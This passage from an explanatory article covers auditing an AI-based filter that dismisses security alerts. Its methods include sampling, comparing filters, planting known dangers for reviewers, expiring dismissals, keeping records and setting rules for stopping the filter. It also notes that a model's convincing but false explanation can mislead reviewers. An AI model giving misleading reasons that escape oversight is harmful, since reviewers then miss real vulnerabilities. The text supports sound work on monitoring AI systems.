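| Kept by both | 32 | 38 |
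| Kept by at least one | 48 | 42 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 42 |
| Dangers that the estimate says both missed | 2 | 0 |
| Dangers that both really missed | 2 | 8 |

In the right-hand column, the two filters agree closely because they miss the same dangers, and the operator wrongly concludes from this agreement that they have found them all.

Filters are likely to share mistakes. The ten language models that Hossain and colleagues tested had correlated errors, and conventional tools may be no more independent. Xiong and Zhang ran four scanners on the same benchmark and found that many of the false alarms were common to several scanners, which they attribute to correlated blind spots. Their evidence concerns false alarms, but a scanner that analyzes a piece of code incorrectly can also miss a bug. The method is more credible if the filters work in very different ways, for example if one is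 a language model that reads the code and the other is a program analysis tool.

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related estimate to legal documents. Reviewers stop once they have found enough documents according to the estimate or the cautious end of its 95% confidence interval. This worked well in simulations, but such estimates cannot count documents that every search is bound to miss.

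A second filter is still useful for choosing which dismissed alerts to read. In the example with shared mistakes, reviewers who read the alerts that A dismissed and B kept would find two real dangers that A missed. This count is a minimum, since A may also have missed dangers that B dismissed, so a high count can show that A is a bad filter, but a low one isn't enough to show that A is good.

### Tracing incidents back to dismissals

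Some dismissed dangers are discovered later, when a program crashes, an outside researcher reports a vulnerability or a company publishes a fix. Reviewers can then search the dismissed alerts for one about the same line of code. The overlooked bug that EVIDENT recovered matched a vendor patch, so comparing the patches with the dismissed alerts could also have found it.

These cases are valuable because nobody selected or invented them. They include the subtle dangers that are missing from collections of known bugs. The operator can add these cases to the set used to choose the cut-off.

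Incidents traced to dismissed alerts don't give a miss rate, though. A crash is hard to overlook, but an attacker who quietly copies a database may leave no trace, so the count is biased towards obvious dangers. The count also lags. If bugs take a year to surface, a filter installed last month will have a perfect record however poor it is. An operator should treat a traced incident as proof of a miss, but the absence of incidents as very weak evidence that the filter works.

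### Reviewers who rarely see a real danger

Random samples, weighted samples and comparisons of two filters all rely on people recognising real dangers, and people miss a larger share of them when they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) that drew attention to this problem. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later studies found this low-prevalence effect with letters on a screen, driving hazards, baggage scans and mammograms, and trained radiologists and airport officers are susceptible too.

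People seem to demand more evidence before they report something rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a consistent finding, and its meta-analysis covers 62 comparisons from 29 publications. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses more to drifting attention.

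These experiments mostly use pictures that people search in seconds, while an alert about code can take 20 minutes of reasoning, so the effect may differ in size or even direction. Caruso and colleagues cite sorting tasks in which people who got no feedback did the opposite and began to count doubtful cases as the rare kind. Reviewers of dismissed alerts usually get no feedback either. But with only 1 real alert in 1,000, an audit sample has far fewer targets than these laboratory tests, so assuming that reviewers catch everything would be rash.

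*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down, and only one worked. They inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. This also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the extra targets through the task instead. Their 102 participants looked for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, with feedback after each, made people better at finding the Ts in the original 250, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the more often a kind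 appeared in the extra displays, the more people improved at finding it. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

An auditor can use the same idea by mixing 30 known dangers into the 300 dismissed alerts before reviewers read them. About 1 alert in 11 is then a real danger, instead of 1 in 1,000, which may keep the reviewers attentive. The 30 should cover every kind of danger that matters, since practice at spotting null-pointer bugs may not help reviewers spot missing permission checks.

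The planted alerts also measure how often reviewers recognise real dangers. If reviewers can be relied on to recognise at least 70% of them, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the limit by 0.7. When reviewers find no real alerts in a sample of 300, the pile could then still contain up to about 143 instead of 100, and recall could be as low as 22%. The 70% has to be a cautious figure, and 30 planted alerts give only a rough estimate of the reviewers' recognition rate.

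### When reviewers disagree

A single label can change the result of an audit. If reviewers decide that one of the 300 sampled alerts is real, the number of real alerts that could remain in the dismissed pile rises from about 100 to about 155, and the lowest possible recall falls from 29% to 20%. Reviewers who know this have a reason to argue about that alert.

At Tencent, developers must write down why they consider an alarm false, and a second reviewer re-examines dismissed alarms. Du and colleagues report that unresolved cases go to more senior reviewers. An audit can work similarly, with two people judging each alert separately and a third deciding when they differ. Any alert that remains in dispute should count as real when the operator calculates how high the miss rate could be. This may overestimate the miss rate, but that is less harmful than underestimating it.

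Reviewers should also judge the code before they read the filter's explanation, because a convincing but false explanation that led the model to dismiss an alert may persuade them too. Mixing in some alerts that the filter kept, without labeling them, makes it harder for reviewers to assume that every alert is harmless.

### When a dismissal should expire

A dismissal that was right when it was made can become wrong later. Programmers often dismiss a static analyser's warning by adding a suppression, a special comment in the code that stops the warning from appearing again. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,873 suppressions in ten open-source Python projects and found that 952 (50.8%) were useless.

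A useless suppression is one that no longer hides any warning, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the dismissals were mistaken. Often somebody fixed the code and forgot the comment. For example, a programmer may suppress a warning about a badly named class, then rename the class and leave the suppression in place. In 99 cases, the analyser's makers had renamed the warning.

An old suppression can hide a new problem. Hu and colleagues followed 1,537 suppressions over time and found 59 that later hid additional warnings, at least 184 in all. One comment near the top of a file hid three warnings at first and then 56 more, all of them more than 260 lines further down. Six suppressions hid no warnings until a change elsewhere produced some. In 36 of the 59 cases, the new warnings came from a change by someone other than the programmer who had added the suppression, and the average gap was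 231 days.

In a larger set of 46 Python projects, only about 0.5% of suppressions concerned security, so the 184 hidden warnings may include few or no vulnerabilities, but suppressions would hide serious warnings in the same way. Suppressions that covered a whole file accounted for 34 of the 59 cases, although they are a small minority of all suppressions. A filter should therefore dismiss alerts one at a time, never by whole file or category.

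A dismissal should reopen when something it relied on changes:

- **Code.** Somebody edits a file that the filter read to reach its verdict, or adds a new call to the function.
- **Configuration.** An administrator turns on a feature that was off, or the program moves to a different environment.
- **Threat.** Researchers publish a new way to exploit the flaw, or a chatbot account with a dismissed alert raises another.
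- **Filter.** An audit finds that the filter wrongly dismissed a similar alert for the same reason.

VEX justifications help here because each one specifies what would make it invalid. Some changes don't show up in the code or settings, so every dismissal also needs an end date. Hu and colleagues suggest that tools should bring suppressed warnings back after a set time, because developers may forget problems they meant to put off only temporarily.

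If every dismissed alert were reopened after every edit, reviewers would have to do the work that the filter was meant to save. Reopened alerts can go through the filter again first, so that people review only the ones it now keeps. If the program changes daily, it is enough to reopen an alert when the files or settings behind its dismissal change.

### What to record

None of this is possible if the filter deletes the alerts it dismisses. A record costs almost nothing to store, and each part of it has a use:

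| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The alert, with the exact versions of the code and the detector | Lets a reviewer see what the filter saw |
| The model, prompt, score and cut-off | Identifies other dismissals by the same version after a mistake |
| The reason, as a specific claim with the lines that support it | Gives a reviewer something to check |
| The files, settings and library versions behind the reason | Reopens the alert when one of them changes |
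| The end date | Reopens the alert if nothing else does |
| The alert's chance of selection for an audit, and the result | Allows the operator to weight the findings correctly |

A reason for dismissing an alert should be specific enough to check, such as "The count is never above 16, because line 12 rejects larger values." That reason is valid only until somebody changes line 12. "The model judged this safe" is not a usable reason, because nobody can say what would make it false.

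Records of conversations are more sensitive. A company that has promised not to keep a customer's data can't return to a dismissed conversation six months later. If its agreement allows, it can audit a sample before deleting the data. Otherwise, it will never know the miss rate for those customers.

### Results that should stop the filter

The operator should decide before the audit which results would lead them to stop using the filter. If they wait until afterwards, they can too easily dismiss a single real danger in the sample as an exception.

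If the filter met a threshold of at most 1 real danger per 40,000 dismissed alerts, a random sample of 300 dismissed alerts would contain a real danger less than 1% of the time. Finding even one is therefore strong evidence that the filter is dismissing too many alerts.

A looser limit needs a larger sample and leaves room for doubt. Suppose the limit is 1 real danger in 1,000 dismissed alerts, and reviewers read 3,000 from a very large pile:

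| Real dangers found | What the audit supports |
|---|---|
| 0 | The rate is below the limit, with 95% confidence |
| 1 to 6 | The rate could be above or below the limit |
| 7 or more | The rate is above the limit, since a filter exactly at the limit would produce this result only about 3% of the time |

If the sample contains one to six missed dangers, the decision depends on whether the filter has to be proven safe or proven unsafe. One rule lets the filter keep running until someone shows that it is unsafe, which takes seven missed dangers. The other lets it dismiss alerts only after someone has shown that it is safe, so a single missed danger stops it. The second rule is better when a missed danger does far more harm than an extra review. An operator who finds it too strict can pay for a larger sample.

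A clean audit also shouldn't cancel an earlier bad one. A filter exactly at the limit passes a test like this 5% of the time, so if the operator repeats the test every week, the filter has a 64% chance of passing at least once within 20 weeks. Reading more alerts after a bad result until the average improves also makes a misleading pass more likely, unless the plan allowed for it from the start.

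Operators should stop the filter without any calculation if investigators trace an incident to a dismissed alert of a kind that the filter was supposed to keep. They should also stop it if it dismisses a planted danger that it kept last month, because the model or the prompt has probably changed.

After the filter stops dismissing alerts, it can still rank them so that people read the most suspicious ones first. Meanwhile, the operator reopens every dismissal that shares a wrong reason, type of bug or model version with the mistaken one. The operator can then use the audit's findings to improve the filter. But Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn that the same findings can't be used to test the improved filter, because it was designed to get those cases right. The operator needs to test it on a fresh random sample before letting it dismiss alerts again.
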